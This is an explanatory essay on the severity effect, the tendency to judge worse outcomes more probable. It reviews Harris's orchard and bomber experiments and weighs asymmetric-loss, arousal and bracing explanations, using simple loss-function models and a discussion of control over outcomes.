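# Belief distortion and response bias as explanations of the severity effect

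## The severity effect and its three proposed explanations

The severity effect is the tendency to judge a bad outcome more probable when it is more severe, even though the evidence about its likelihood is the same. It is puzzling because expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, requires people to judge separately how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, then multiply the two. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should therefore estimate the chance of rain without considering how bad a soaking would be. If a soaking is ten times as bad as the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, it makes sense to carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If the evidence supports a 6% chance but dread of the soaking pushes the estimate up to 13%, the person has counted the badness of the soaking twice and carries the umbrella when the evidence doesn't justify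 it.

If a forecaster misjudges the chance of rain, their record will eventually show it. Nobody has such a record for nuclear war or for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, so anyone who wants to use the probabilities people state for these events has to ask how much of the number comes from the evidence and how much from how terrible the outcome would be.

### The orchard experiments

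Some of the most direct evidence for the effect comes from Harris's (2009) doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*. Internet volunteers saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing a tree in an orchard. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. One group read that a pesticide had made the bad apples fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter kept picking fruit there despite his warnings. The other group read that the bad apples were merely sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random, on a scale from 0% to 100% in five-point steps.

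Each person did this for three grids, in which under 5%, exactly 50% and over 90% of the trees were bad. Counting the cells would have taken too long, so people had to estimate, but the information they needed was in front of them. Both groups saw identical grids, and Harris assigned people to the two stories at random, so a systematic difference between the groups has to come from the stories.

In Study 1, participants who had read about poison gave higher estimates on all three grids. Harris recruited 100 people and kept 73 after excluding minors, repeat entries from the same internet address, people who gave their age as 90 or over, anyone whose three answers were in the wrong order, and anyone who took 15 minutes or more and so might have been counting. Losing over a quarter of the sample is not ideal. For Study 2, Harris reran the experiment unchanged and kept recruiting until each group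 had 50 usable participants, and the effect appeared again.

Study 3 dealt with a weakness in the stories. In the original version only the poison group had read about a pesticide and a worried father, so the two texts differed in more than the severity of the outcome. Harris now put a contaminated pesticide and a worried father into both, changed the colours to blue and black, and used grids with roughly 20%, 50% and 80% bad trees. After exclusions 227 people remained, and the poison group's estimates were again higher. (The degrees of freedom reported for this test fit 208 people, so some answers seem to have dropped out of it.)

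Harris measures the size of the effect by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that one factor accounts for after excluding the variation explained by the study's other factors. It was .09 in Study 1, .04 in Study 2 and .02 in Study 3. By the usual rule of thumb, .01 is small and .06 is medium. The effect appeared in all three studies but got smaller each time, and in Studies 2 and 3 it only narrowly reached conventional statistical significance. It is still surprising that it appeared at all, since the participants had no connection to the farmer and nothing to gain or lose. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) published the three studies in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, together with two experiments on whether the effect depends on someone still being able to act.

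### Why real events make a poor test

Researchers use an invented orchard to study fear of disaster because real events, such as house fires, cancers and plane crashes, differ in much besides severity. Asking people about real events would be simpler, but if they overestimated the chances of the worst ones, something other than severity could be the cause.

Severe and mild events differ most obviously in their base rate, meaning how often events of that kind occur. Very bad things tend to be rarer than mildly bad things, and this can hide a severity effect completely. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, describes earlier work with Hilton in which people put a number on the phrase "slight chance". Most gave a higher number to a slight chance of gastric disturbances than to a slight chance of skin cancer, which looks like the severity effect in reverse, but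 stomach trouble is much more common. Among people who thought the two equally common in their own case, skin cancer got the higher number.

Publicity can have the opposite effect. In *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, people overestimated how many avoidable deaths come from injuries, infectious disease, drugs and alcohol, and underestimated cancer and cardiovascular disease. People may overestimate a cause such as homicide simply because they have read a lot about it. The same paper cites US figures in which violent deaths receive more than two thirds of the news coverage given to causes of death but make up fewer than 3% of deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) repeated the comparison with the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News, and FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) reports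 that the imbalance remains: the three outlets cover homicides and drug overdoses heavily, and heart disease and cancer comparatively little.

Even experts' errors are hard to interpret. Harris discusses a reanalysis of medical data in which diagnosticians overestimated the probability that a lesion was a malignant tumour rather than a harmless cyst or a normal variation. The severity of malignant tumours could explain this, but so could their rarity, since people overestimate the probability of rare events whether or not they are frightening. Individual knowledge also complicates interpretation, because a person with a family history of a disease should give a higher estimate than a person without one.

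Attaching money to a neutral event doesn't help much either. In a 1965 experiment by Pruitt and Hoge, participants watched a series of flashes from two lights and rated the probability that the next flash would come from a particular light. A flash from that light could win or lose them up to 50 cents. Their ratings rose with the payoff, so they rated losses as less likely than gains. Harris objects that people who volunteer for an experiment don't expect to leave it owing the experimenter money, so they may reasonably have guessed that the losing flashes would be rare.

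### Overestimating small chances is a separate error

The orchard data contain a second error that has nothing to do with poison. On the grid with under 5% bad trees, people who had read about sour apples gave an average answer of about 13%, which was far too high even though the outcome was not terrible.

Random error alone can make people overestimate rare events. A person looking at a grid with 4% bad trees can underestimate the figure by at most four percentage points but overestimate it by up to 96. If guesses vary randomly, their average therefore drifts up towards the middle of the scale. For very common events, it drifts down for the same reason. So an overestimate of a rare disaster is not, by itself, evidence that severity inflated it. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain the drift this way and conclude that researchers should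 test for a severity effect by comparing two groups that differ only in how bad the outcome is, not by comparing either group with the true figure.

Their own experiments illustrate the point. These mainly tested whether people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to themselves than to others, and found no sign of it, but they also varied severity. In Study 3 of that paper, 389 people in the United States judged two situations. In one, a player rolls a die four times, and two or more sixes either cost the player $100 or cost nothing. In the other, a container falls from the air and may land on a city's water supply, where its contents would either kill thousands of people or make the water taste very slightly different.

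Harris and colleagues found the severity effect again. People gave higher probabilities to the severe outcomes, and the reported test implies a partial eta squared of about .025, similar to that of the third orchard study. Given the answers, a statistical model that included severity was 13 times as likely as one that left it out. The dice stories are not perfectly matched, since the version with the loss also features a rich, rude stranger who takes the money. The container stories are closer to the orchard design. Answers were also too high overall. The true chance of two or more sixes in four rolls is about 13%, but the average answer across both versions was about 23%.

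The results with real money were more mixed. The game in Study 4 was to draw four counters from a bag of six, putting each one back, and people estimated how likely the single red counter was to come up at least once. The average estimate was 45.7% when the red counter would cost the player £5, and 37.2% when it would cost nothing. The correct answer is about 52%, so both groups were too low and severity moved the estimates closer to the truth. Study 5, an improved rerun with 189 people in the analysis, showed no overall effect of severity. The researchers could find no reliable difference between the two studies and attributed the discrepancy to sampling noise, which is plausible for an effect this small.

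Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify the threatening patterns correctly, especially when the signals were ambiguous. This wishful thinking would lower the judged probability of harm. The task is quite different from reading a grid and writing down a percentage, so the result doesn't refute the orchard studies, but it makes it hard to believe that severity raises every judgment of likelihood.

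### From evidence to the stated number

Harris divides estimation into three stages. A person gathers evidence, forms an internal estimate from it, and then reports a number or phrase when asked. The internal estimate is the person's credence, or how probable they take the outcome to be, whether or not they tell anyone. What they report is their stated estimate, which can differ from their credence.

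Suppose a participant would have said 15% if the apples were sour, but says 20% because they are poisonous. One explanation is belief distortion, in which how good or bad the outcome would be changes the credence itself, so the participant now believes 20%. Another is response bias, a gap between the credence and the stated estimate. In that case the participant still believes 15% but says 20% to be on the safe side. The stated estimate is 20% either way, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

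Response bias of this kind is plausible. In an old type of experiment, people guess whether they will draw a marked card from a deck, and they say yes more often when the marked card wins a prize. Windschitl and colleagues, whose work Harris cites, argue that people are knowingly making a hopeful guess and still base their credence on the makeup of the deck, not on the prize.

The orchard effect does not seem to arise in the first stage, the gathering of evidence. Both groups could see the same grid throughout. If the poison story had made people look harder, their estimates should have been more accurate, but the poison group's estimates were less accurate on the grids where few or half of the trees were bad. If people had drawn on their general knowledge of apples, this would have worked against the effect, since sour apples are far more common than lethal ones. The remaining possibilities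 are that severity affects the credence or the report. Harris leans towards the credence but admits that the matter is hard to settle.

### Three explanations, two questions

Researchers have offered three explanations for why a worse outcome should get a higher number.

- **Asymmetric loss.** Underestimating a grave danger usually costs more than overestimating it by the same amount, so people err on the high side, as Weber argued in 1994.
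- **Arousal misattribution.** According to Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, having a stake in an outcome, good or bad, causes bodily excitement, which people mistake for a sign that the outcome is likely.
- **Bracing.** People lower their expectations shortly before news arrives so that bad news will hurt less, a habit that Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd, in *Is Optimism Always Best?* (2006), describe among students about to receive exam grades.

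The three explanations propose different causes of the inflation. Whether the inflation is belief distortion or response bias is a separate question, about the stage at which it enters.

Asymmetric loss can explain a severity effect whether or not people believe the probabilities they state. Suppose two doctors have evidence supporting a 5% chance that a patient has a dangerous infection, and both say 10%. One believes 5% but says 10% because a patient who hears 5% may not come back for the test. The other has dwelt on the harm a missed infection would do and has come to believe 10%. The unequal consequences of error explain both answers, but only the second doctor would bet as if the chance were 10%. So even good evidence that people respond to the consequences of error cannot show whether they believe what they say. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, a study of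 weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, reports a severity effect that fits asymmetric loss and states that the psychological mechanism needs further testing.

The other two explanations are harder to interpret as response bias. Someone who takes a pounding heart as a sign that disaster is likely has changed their credence; if they had dismissed the feeling and kept their old view, there would be no misattribution. Bracing must also change the credence, because a person who predicts a bad grade aloud while privately expecting a good one is not protected from disappointment. Sweeny and colleagues do mention that some people voice a gloomy prediction because they feel a cheerful one would jinx the result, and this related habit can change the report alone.

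## How unequal costs of error can raise a stated probability

Weber treats a probability like any other quantity a person has to guess. If guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high, it makes sense to guess a little high. The argument depends on three premises, and the last is the hardest to establish.

First, the person must be unsure what the probability is. A patient who hears that there is "a slight chance" of skin cancer has not been given a number, and people interpret such phrases very differently. In the surveys Weber cites, people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, most often about 80%. A patient who has to choose one figure can therefore guess too high or too low.

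Underestimating and overestimating the probability must also differ in how much harm they do. A patient who puts the chance of skin cancer too low may skip check-ups and die, while one who puts it too high has some unnecessary check-ups and is then relieved. This difference grows as the disease gets worse, and for a trivial complaint neither mistake matters much.

Finally, the explanation requires people to lean away from the more serious mistake. Weber's main evidence comes from signal-detection experiments, in which people try to pick out faint signals. When the penalties for misses and false alarms change, people change how readily they report a signal, with little effort and sometimes without noticing. This is good evidence that people respond to penalties, but saying "yes, I heard it" is closer to placing a bet than to stating a probability. To explain how people come to lean this way,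 Weber suggests that they start from a best guess, imagine values above and below it, and spend longer on the higher ones out of fear.

If all three premises hold, people should give higher probability estimates for worse outcomes. Under the theory, estimates should not shift if underestimating and overestimating are equally bad, and they should fall if overestimating is worse.

### The price of a used Volvo

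Weber's worked example uses a model that Birnbaum and Stegner published in 1979. Someone wants to know the true value of a vintage Volvo. A trusted mechanic says $2,300, and an uncle who likes to fix his own cars says $1,800. The mechanic knows more, so his figure gets a weight of 0.7 and the uncle's gets 0.3, which gives a weighted average of $2,150.

The model then adjusts this average by a fraction of the $500 disagreement. Weber uses a quarter, or $125. A buyer worries about paying too much and subtracts it to get $2,025. A seller worries about accepting too little and adds it to get $2,275. In effect, the buyer has cut the mechanic's weight to 0.45 and the seller has raised it to 0.95, though neither learned anything new about the mechanic. If both advisers had said $2,150, the adjustment would be zero, and buyer and seller would give the same answer.

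Weber's quarter example is an illustration, but Birnbaum and Stegner observed the pattern when they asked people to judge a car's "true" value as the agent of either the buyer or the seller. Buyers' agents gave more weight to the low estimates, and sellers' agents gave more weight to the high ones.

Whether this carries over to probabilities is less clear. A person acting for a buyer may answer a question about true value with a price they would be happy to pay. Harris describes a later version by Birnbaum and colleagues in which the instructions asked outright for the highest price a buyer should pay, which is a question about what to do.

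Weber credits Kahneman with a rival explanation, that extreme figures may get extra weight just because they are noticeable. Weber proposes changing each of the penalties and the display while holding the other fixed. If costs drive the effect, only the penalties should matter. Weber expects that both play a part.

### If the true chance is uncertain

Two simple models show how large the shift should be. Both are models of response bias, because the person's credence stays the same and only the report changes. This loss-adjusted report is a stated estimate moved away from the credence to avoid the more harmful error.

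In the first model, the harm has some true chance that the person doesn't know. Each percentage point of underestimate costs a, and each point of overestimate costs b. Now consider raising the report by one point. This saves a if the true chance is higher than the report, and costs b if it is lower. Raising the report is therefore worthwhile as long as

a × P(true chance is higher) > b × P(true chance is lower).

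The best report is the point where the two sides balance. A share a/(a + b) of the person's uncertainty lies below this point, so statisticians call it the a/(a + b) quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general result and traces it to textbooks of the 1960s.

Suppose the person's uncertainty follows a Beta(2, 18) distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion and roughly what someone might think after seeing 2 bad cases among 20. The mean is 10%, which is also the person's credence that the harm will occur. If overestimating and underestimating cost the same, the best report is the median, about 8.7%. If underestimating costs nine times as much, the best report is the 90th percentile, about 19%. If it costs 99 times as much, the best report is about 30%.

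Equal costs give a report of 8.7%, the median, and not 10%, the mean, because the distribution has a long tail of high values that pulls the mean above the median. This difference has nothing to do with severity. As Gneiting explains, a penalty based on squared error would make the mean the best report. The shift due to unequal costs therefore has to be measured from 8.7%. A person for whom the cost of underestimating was about 1.4 times the cost of overestimating would report exactly 10% and look unbiased.

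More evidence makes the shift smaller. Someone who has seen 20 bad cases among 200 also has a credence of about 10%, but is much less uncertain about the true rate. If underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating, the best report rises only to about 13%.

### If the outcome decides the penalty

People find out whether a disaster happened but rarely what its true chance was, so they blame forecasters based on the outcome. A forecaster who said 5% before a flood will be blamed more than one who said 20% before a dry spell.

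The second model therefore scores the report against what happens. Write p for the credence and r for the report, both as fractions. If the harm occurs, the penalty is k(1 − r)², where k is how many times as heavily a miss counts as a false alarm. If it doesn't occur, the penalty is r². The expected penalty is

kp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = k × p/(1 − p).

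So the best report multiplies the odds by k. A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If misses count three times as heavily, the odds become 3 to 19, and the best report is 3/22, or about 13.6%. Reporting 13.6% instead of 5% reduces the expected penalty only modestly, from 0.138 to 0.130. The same answer follows from a theorem of Gneiting's, which shows that weighting the penalties by outcome has the same effect as reweighting the probabilities.

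When k equals 1, the best report is the credence itself. A penalty with this property is called proper. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that many proper penalties punish errors in one direction more than equal errors in the other. The logarithmic penalty, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true chance is 5%, reporting 2.5% adds about twice as much to the expected penalty as reporting 7.5%, but someone with a credence of 5% still minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 5%.

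This is a problem for the simplest version of Weber's argument. Whether the best report moves depends on how the loss grows with the size of the error, not only on whether one error is worse than an equal error in the other direction. People who discuss asymmetric loss in everyday settings seldom specify how the loss grows.

### What the models predict

Equal costs should produce no shift in either model, provided the first model uses the median as its starting point. If false alarms cost more, both models predict a lower report. With the Beta(2, 18) distribution and overestimates nine times as costly as underestimates, the best report is about 2.8%.

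Harris proposes a test of this reversal using the orchard scenario. Suppose the bad apples cause a day of stomach cramps, and the farmer can keep his daughter away from them only by moving to a farm 50 miles away and changing her school. Overestimating the danger would now be the worse mistake, so people should give lower estimates than usual. A drop would be stronger evidence for asymmetric loss than another rise, because few other explanations of the severity effect would predict it. Harris also argues that errors have these consequences only if a decision may still follow from the estimate, so controllability provides a further test.

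The two models give different results when the person knows the chance exactly. In the first model, the costs then make no difference, because every quantile is the same number. In the second model, they still matter. Someone who knows that a die is fair, and for whom misses count three times as heavily, should put the chance of a six at 37.5%, because that answer minimises the penalty even though it is plainly wrong about the die. Weber's requirement that the probability be uncertain fits the first model. The original orchard experiments can't separate the two, because participants estimated the share of bad trees from a picture rather than reading an exact figure. If the severity effect vanished when the exact percentage of bad trees was printed above the grid, that would favour the first model.

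Neither model predicts the size of the effect well. People who read about sour apples gave an average answer of about 13% on the orchard grid with the fewest bad trees. If they would otherwise have given the same answer for poisoned apples, and missing a fatal poisoning were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the second model would raise their answer to about 60%. Harris found far smaller effects. Perhaps readers give little weight to an invented farmer's losses, or perhaps they resist most of the pressure to adjust their answers. Since nobody measured k, the theory is consistent with almost any upward shift, so the direction of the effect is a better test than its size.

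### The dispute over good outcomes

Weber thinks that underestimating the chance of a good outcome is also harmful. A person who expects to succeed may try harder and so succeed, while a person who puts the chance too low gives up that benefit, and the loss is greater when the outcome is better. Asymmetric loss should then inflate the stated probability of very good outcomes as well as very bad ones. Weber cites work by Cohen and Wallsten (1991) in which people interpreted probability phrases as higher numbers when the outcome was more attractive.

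Harris rejects this, arguing that a cost is a negative consequence. A possible good outcome either happens, which is good, or doesn't, which leaves things as they were, so by this definition it cannot create an asymmetric loss.

Four of Harris's experiments tested whether people inflate the probability of good outcomes, using the same kind of grid as the orchard studies. In one, an employee picked a box that might contain either a diamond-encrusted Rolex worth £9,820 or a Rolex paperweight worth £9.99. Two others described scientists searching a rainforest for plants that might cure either cancer or cold sores. In the last, students estimated their own chance of drawing a black straw from a tin of birdseed, and for half of them a black straw won the Mars bar in front of the tin.

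None of the four found an effect. Harris pooled the first three and calculated that the data were between three and eight times as likely, depending on the grid, if the attractiveness of the outcome made no difference as if it did. This is decent evidence against a general habit of wishful thinking.

It is much weaker evidence against Weber. In the orchard story, the farmer asked for the estimate and might have acted on it. In these four experiments, nobody in the story asked for an estimate, and no decision depended on it. An underestimate would have done no harm, so asymmetric loss predicts no effect, whether Weber or Harris is right about good outcomes. Harris acknowledges the difference and suggests a version in which the leader of the rainforest expedition asks for the estimate before deciding whether to go.

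That example also shows what is wrong with the definition. If the leader underestimates the chance of finding a cure for cancer and cancels the trip, the world may lose the cure, and it would be strange to say that this mistake did no harm. Weber is right that underestimating the chance of a good outcome can do harm, but not that it generally does. Confidence may help a student before an exam, but it doesn't help someone holding a lottery ticket and only tempts them to buy more. Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the chance depends on the case.

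### Is the inflation rational?

Harris describes the severity effect as a rational response to uncertainty. People know that their estimates may be wrong, so they protect themselves against the worse mistake. The two models support this only if the penalties apply to the report itself. Usually a report does harm only when somebody acts on it, and that person can consider the harm separately from the probability.

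In an everyday example from Econlib (2011), someone with a sore throat expects to need four lozenges during the day but carries eight, because running out is worse than carrying too many. Their estimate of how many they will need does not change.

The same approach works for probabilities as for the umbrella. If a fence around the orchard is certain to prevent a poisoning and costs a tenth as much as the poisoning would, the farmer should build it when the chance of poisoning is above 10%. That threshold already accounts for how bad a poisoning would be, so an adviser who believes the chance is 5% but says 13.6% to be safe leads the farmer to build a fence that isn't worth the money.

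Harris accepts this point, calls it "double-counting", and agrees that it would be irrational under expected utility theory. The thesis proposes asking some participants both to estimate the chance and to decide about the fence. If people know how to avoid double-counting, their estimates should fall to the level given for harmless apples once they can express their caution through the decision.

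Raising the threshold to match the inflated number avoids double-counting, but it makes the inflation pointless. Tripling the odds and building the fence if the resulting probability is above 25% leads to the same choices as leaving the odds alone and building above 10%. The inflated number also misleads anyone whose costs are different, such as an insurer or a neighbour with a cheaper fence.

Developers of medical prediction models face the same choice. When a disease is rare, they often rebalance the data used to build the model, such as by duplicating the records of sick patients or generating artificial ones (a technique called SMOTE). This resembles the second model above, because sick patients count for more and the predicted risks go up. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the results, including simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) in which rebalanced models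 strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome. Rebalancing improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms no more than changing the threshold did. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that standard corrections could not fully repair the inflated risks afterwards. These results show in practice that caution doesn't require a distorted probability, though they aren't evidence about human psychology.

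A loss-adjusted report can still be reasonable in some situations. A doctor may know that a patient will ignore any risk below 10%, and be unable to change that threshold. Saying 10% when the evidence supports 5% may then save a life, though it is a kind of lie and works only until the patient realizes what the doctor is doing. Engineers can do something similar openly. *The Use of Precautionary Loss Functions in Risk Analysis* (1996) proposes a penalty that grows without limit as an estimate approaches zero, so that analysts don't underestimate low failure rates. Readers who know the formula can allow for it, which they can't do when someone adds a safety margin to a probability without telling them.

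Gneiting recommends telling forecasters how their answers will be scored or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean of their probability distribution. A request for a "best estimate" does neither, so a cautious person may reasonably take it as an invitation to err on the safe side.

People may be better at separating probability from the costs of error than the severity effect suggests. Weber cites a study by Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1992) in which people asked directly for probabilities gave unbiased answers, and another by Kirkpatrick and Epstein (1992) in which people could know that two urns offered the same chance and still prefer to draw from one of them. Weber interprets this to mean that the costs of error often affect people's choices, by adding weight to the outcome that matters most, while the probability they state stays roughly in line with the evidence.

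## Whether the effect depends on control over the outcome

If people raise their estimates to avoid the more harmful mistake, they should stop doing so when neither mistake does any harm. Harris gives the example of someone whose colleague is in hospital with meningitis. If they underestimate their own chance of catching it, they may get treatment too late. If nobody could prevent or treat the disease, an underestimate would lead to the same outcome as an accurate estimate, and the disease's severity would be no reason to raise or lower the estimate.

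This prediction doesn't follow from arousal misattribution or bracing, since people can be agitated or prepare themselves for bad news even when they can't affect the outcome. Varying people's control over the outcome is therefore one way to tell the explanations apart.

The quantile model of asymmetric loss makes the prediction more precise. Suppose that each percentage point of error in either direction carries a penalty of c, because people like to be right. Each point of underestimation carries an extra penalty of h, because it may lead somebody to neglect a precaution. The best report is then the (c + h)/(2c + h) quantile of the person's uncertainty. If a decision can follow from the report, h grows with severity, and the best report rises with it. Otherwise h is zero however terrible the outcome is, and the best report is the median.

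So severity and control should raise estimates only in combination. A severe outcome should get a higher estimate than a mild one if somebody can still do something about the outcome, but the same estimate if nobody can. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the other.

### What counts as control

An outcome is controllable in this sense if the estimate may still lead to a decision that could reduce the harm, even if nobody can control the event itself. For Harris, a soaking is controllable because someone who expects rain can take an umbrella.

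Research on optimism usually uses "control" in another sense, to mean people's influence over their own risk. Harris and colleagues point out that non-smokers have good reason to give a below-average estimate of their risk of lung cancer, because they are less likely than the average person to get it. Such influence is evidence about the probability, whereas a decision that may follow from the estimate only changes the consequences of a wrong estimate.

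The two are easy to confuse in an experiment because many precautions reduce the probability of harm. If the farmer fences off his orchard, his daughter is less likely to be poisoned, and a participant who expects a fence could reasonably give a lower estimate. Harris avoids this problem by asking for the chance that an apple would be poisonous if the daughter picked one at random, which a fence would not change.

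Very few real outcomes are completely uncontrollable by this definition. A patient with an incurable disease can still make a will or visit old friends, and will regret an underestimate that leaves no time for either. An experimenter who wants a story in which people have no control has to rule out many such actions.

### Two bomber experiments with no severity effect

Harris took up the question of control because an attempt to extend the orchard result failed. In Study 4, participants read that a British bomber was running out of fuel and that the pilot could avoid a crash only by dropping its bomb. A map showed a river running through land, with a circle marking where the bomb might fall. The bomb would explode only if it hit land. One group read that the land was a densely populated city and that the explosion would kill all the inhabitants, while the other group read that it was uninhabited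 fields. All participants estimated the chance of the bomb hitting land on three maps with rivers of different widths.

Outcome severity made no detectable difference (partial eta squared was .001). Only 61 of the 100 participants remained after exclusions.

The picture was one possible reason, because an orchard is a collection of separate trees and people sometimes reason differently about countable cases than about areas. For Study 5, Harris therefore laid a grid over the map and told participants that the bomb could land in any square inside the circle. In the new story, faulty release equipment and the limited accuracy of an ageing plane's bomb sights were to blame. The study paid 165 participants the equivalent of 50p each, and the analysis included 110 of them. Severity again had no detectable effect, with a partial eta squared of .004.

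Harris then noticed another difference between the stories. The farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, but nobody in the bomber story can change the outcome. The plane is nearly out of fuel, and the bomb will hit the area whether the pilot drops it or crashes with it.

This idea is sensible, but it came after the results, and the bomber studies may instead have had too few participants to detect effects as small as those in the orchard studies. If severity had had as large an effect in the bomber story as in the second orchard study, the chance that both experiments failed to detect it would have been nearly 30%. If the effect had been only as large as in the third orchard study, the chance would have been about 55%.

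The first bomber story also leaves more room for control over the outcome than Harris supposes. Participants read that the pilot could prevent the crash by dropping the bomb, and some may have wondered whether the pilot should drop it there. Neither experiment measured whether participants thought a decision was still open.

### Giving the farmer a fence

Study 6 directly tested whether the effect depends on control. Everyone saw the original orchard grids and read that the bad apples were fatal, so only control varied. After exclusions, 192 of the 247 participants remained. Of these, 93 read that the farmer had tried many ways of keeping his free-spirited daughter out of the orchard and that no feasible steps were left. The other 99 read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of harming her, and that he had asked for their estimate to help him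 decide.

The people who read about the fence gave higher estimates. The reported statistics imply a difference of about three percentage points, averaged over the three grids (partial eta squared = .03). The groups did not differ on the grid where over 90% of the trees were bad. That fits the cost explanation, since a farmer would protect his daughter whether he heard 85% or 95%. Another possible reason is that estimates already near the top of the scale had little room to rise.

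The dangerous fence is an odd choice, because it gives participants a reason not to overestimate. A father who puts it up when it isn't needed exposes his daughter to a new risk. With a harmless fence, overestimating would have done less harm compared with underestimating, which might have produced a bigger difference.

Study 6 had no group with sour apples, so by itself it shows that control raises estimates of a severe outcome, but not that severity stops mattering without control. Harris therefore compared the new results with those of Studies 1 and 2, which used the same grids. The 93 people who read that nothing could be done about the poison gave almost the same answers as the 83 people who had earlier read about sour apples, as the cost explanation predicts. However, the two groups took part in different studies and were not randomly assigned to their stories, so the comparison lacks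 the main advantage of the orchard design.

### The falling-debris experiment

Only Study 7 varied severity and control together. It used the gridded map from the second bomber experiment but replaced the bomb with debris from Royal Air Force (RAF) training flights. Participants read either that the debris would kill anybody beneath it in a densely populated town or that it would litter an uninhabited wasteland.

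In the stories with control, the RAF favoured this site but had not committed to it, and had asked the participant to estimate the chance that debris would land on the town or wasteland rather than in the river. The RAF could not steer falling debris, but it could presumably train elsewhere. In the stories without control, this was the only airspace available, the training was essential, and nobody in the story asked for an estimate. Harris analysed answers from 205 of the 266 participants.

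Estimates were higher when the debris was deadly, and also when the RAF still had a choice. Each factor had a partial eta squared of .02. The interaction between them, which the theory is about, was not statistically significant.

Harris then tested the effect of severity separately in the groups with and without control, and reports a significant effect only in the groups with control. These separate tests don't show that the effect depends on control, although the pattern resembles the predicted result. One effect can be significant and another not when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The test of the interaction addresses that difference.

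The thesis also reports an F value of 2.51 for severity in the groups with control and calls it significant, which can't be right. An F value compares the differences between groups with the random variation within them, and in a study of this size it must exceed about 3.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The 2.51 is most likely a t value, which has to be squared to give F, so F would be 6.3. The other results also imply an F of about 6 with control if the four groups were of roughly equal size, because the overall effect of severity has an F of 4.17 and there is almost no effect without control. So the effect, around four percentage points, is probably significant.

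Correcting the label doesn't produce an interaction. Harris also tests whether the averages fit the predicted pattern, with deadly, controllable debris higher than the other three groups, which are equal. This gives an F of 10.17. But if severity and control had each raised estimates by the observed amount, independently of each other, the same test would still have given a significant F of about 5.8 with groups of equal size. The test therefore can't distinguish the cost explanation from a simpler one in which severity matters with or without control.

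These results are only weak evidence against the theory, because the study was too small to test it properly. If severity really added four points when the outcome was controllable and nothing when it wasn't, an experiment with 205 people would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a significant interaction. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 600 people.

The journal article on these experiments includes the fence and debris studies but leaves out both bomber studies, the two failures that prompted the idea. In its abstract, Harris and colleagues report that people judged a controllable event more likely when it was extremely negative. The data support that claim, but they give much weaker support to Harris's stronger claim in the thesis that the effect appears only for controllable events.

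### A request for help changes more than control

In Studies 6 and 7, the stories with control also differ from the others in that someone in the story asks for the estimate. Harris included this to show participants that their answers might influence the decision, but it means the experiments changed the audience as well as the control. People may answer more cautiously when a worried father asks than when no one in the story does, whether or not he can act on the answer.

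Extra care can't explain the higher answers, because on the grid with under 5% bad trees those answers were further from the truth. A request also doesn't seem to raise every estimate. When the debris was harmless, the reported figures imply, again assuming equal groups, that the RAF's request and the freedom to choose together added only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

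People may still become cautious when somebody asks them about something terrible. A test would need one farmer who asks for an estimate but can't act on it, and another who can put up a fence but never asks for an estimate. If only the request affected people's estimates, the result would look more like response bias, in which people add a margin of safety for the listener's benefit. If being able to put up a fence affected estimates even without a request, response bias would be a less plausible explanation.

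### Why fear should work the other way

Perhaps the poison story simply frightens people, who picture the girl eating the apple and come to think it more likely that she will. Harris cites an experiment by Lerner and Keltner (2001) in which people made to feel afraid were more pessimistic about future events than people made to feel happy or angry.

Harris has a good reply. In Study 6 both groups were thinking about the same poisoned child, so fear of the outcome should have raised both groups' estimates equally. People tend to feel fear when they lack control, so if anything it should have raised the estimates more when the farmer was helpless, but they were higher when he could still act.

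The reply is weaker because no one measured fear. A father considering an electric fence that might hurt his own child could alarm readers more than one who has run out of options, and a direct request for help may draw readers further into the story. Still, the fear explanation requires hopelessness to be less frightening than an open decision, which it normally isn't.

The results also count against an explanation based on surprise. Teigen and Keren (2002) found that people were more surprised by good outcomes than bad ones when chance decided them, but more surprised by bad outcomes when someone had control. If people give lower probabilities to things that would surprise them, control should lower their estimates of bad outcomes, but in Studies 6 and 7 it raised them.

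### Severity effects where no decision seems to follow

Later experiments that were not about control pose the biggest problem for the control account. Harris and colleagues used the story of the falling container alongside a dice game. The story is much like the bomber story, and nobody in it asked for an estimate or had a decision to make. Yet severity raised estimates across the two tasks, and the size of the effect did not differ reliably between them. The experiment had more than six times as many participants as the first bomber study, so it had a much better chance of detecting a small effect.

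A defender of the control account could argue that both stories imply a decision. The container would poison the water supply, and a warning not to drink the water could save lives. In the dice game, a rich stranger proposes a bet, which a sensible person might refuse. Both points are fair, but the stories mention neither a warning nor a refusal.

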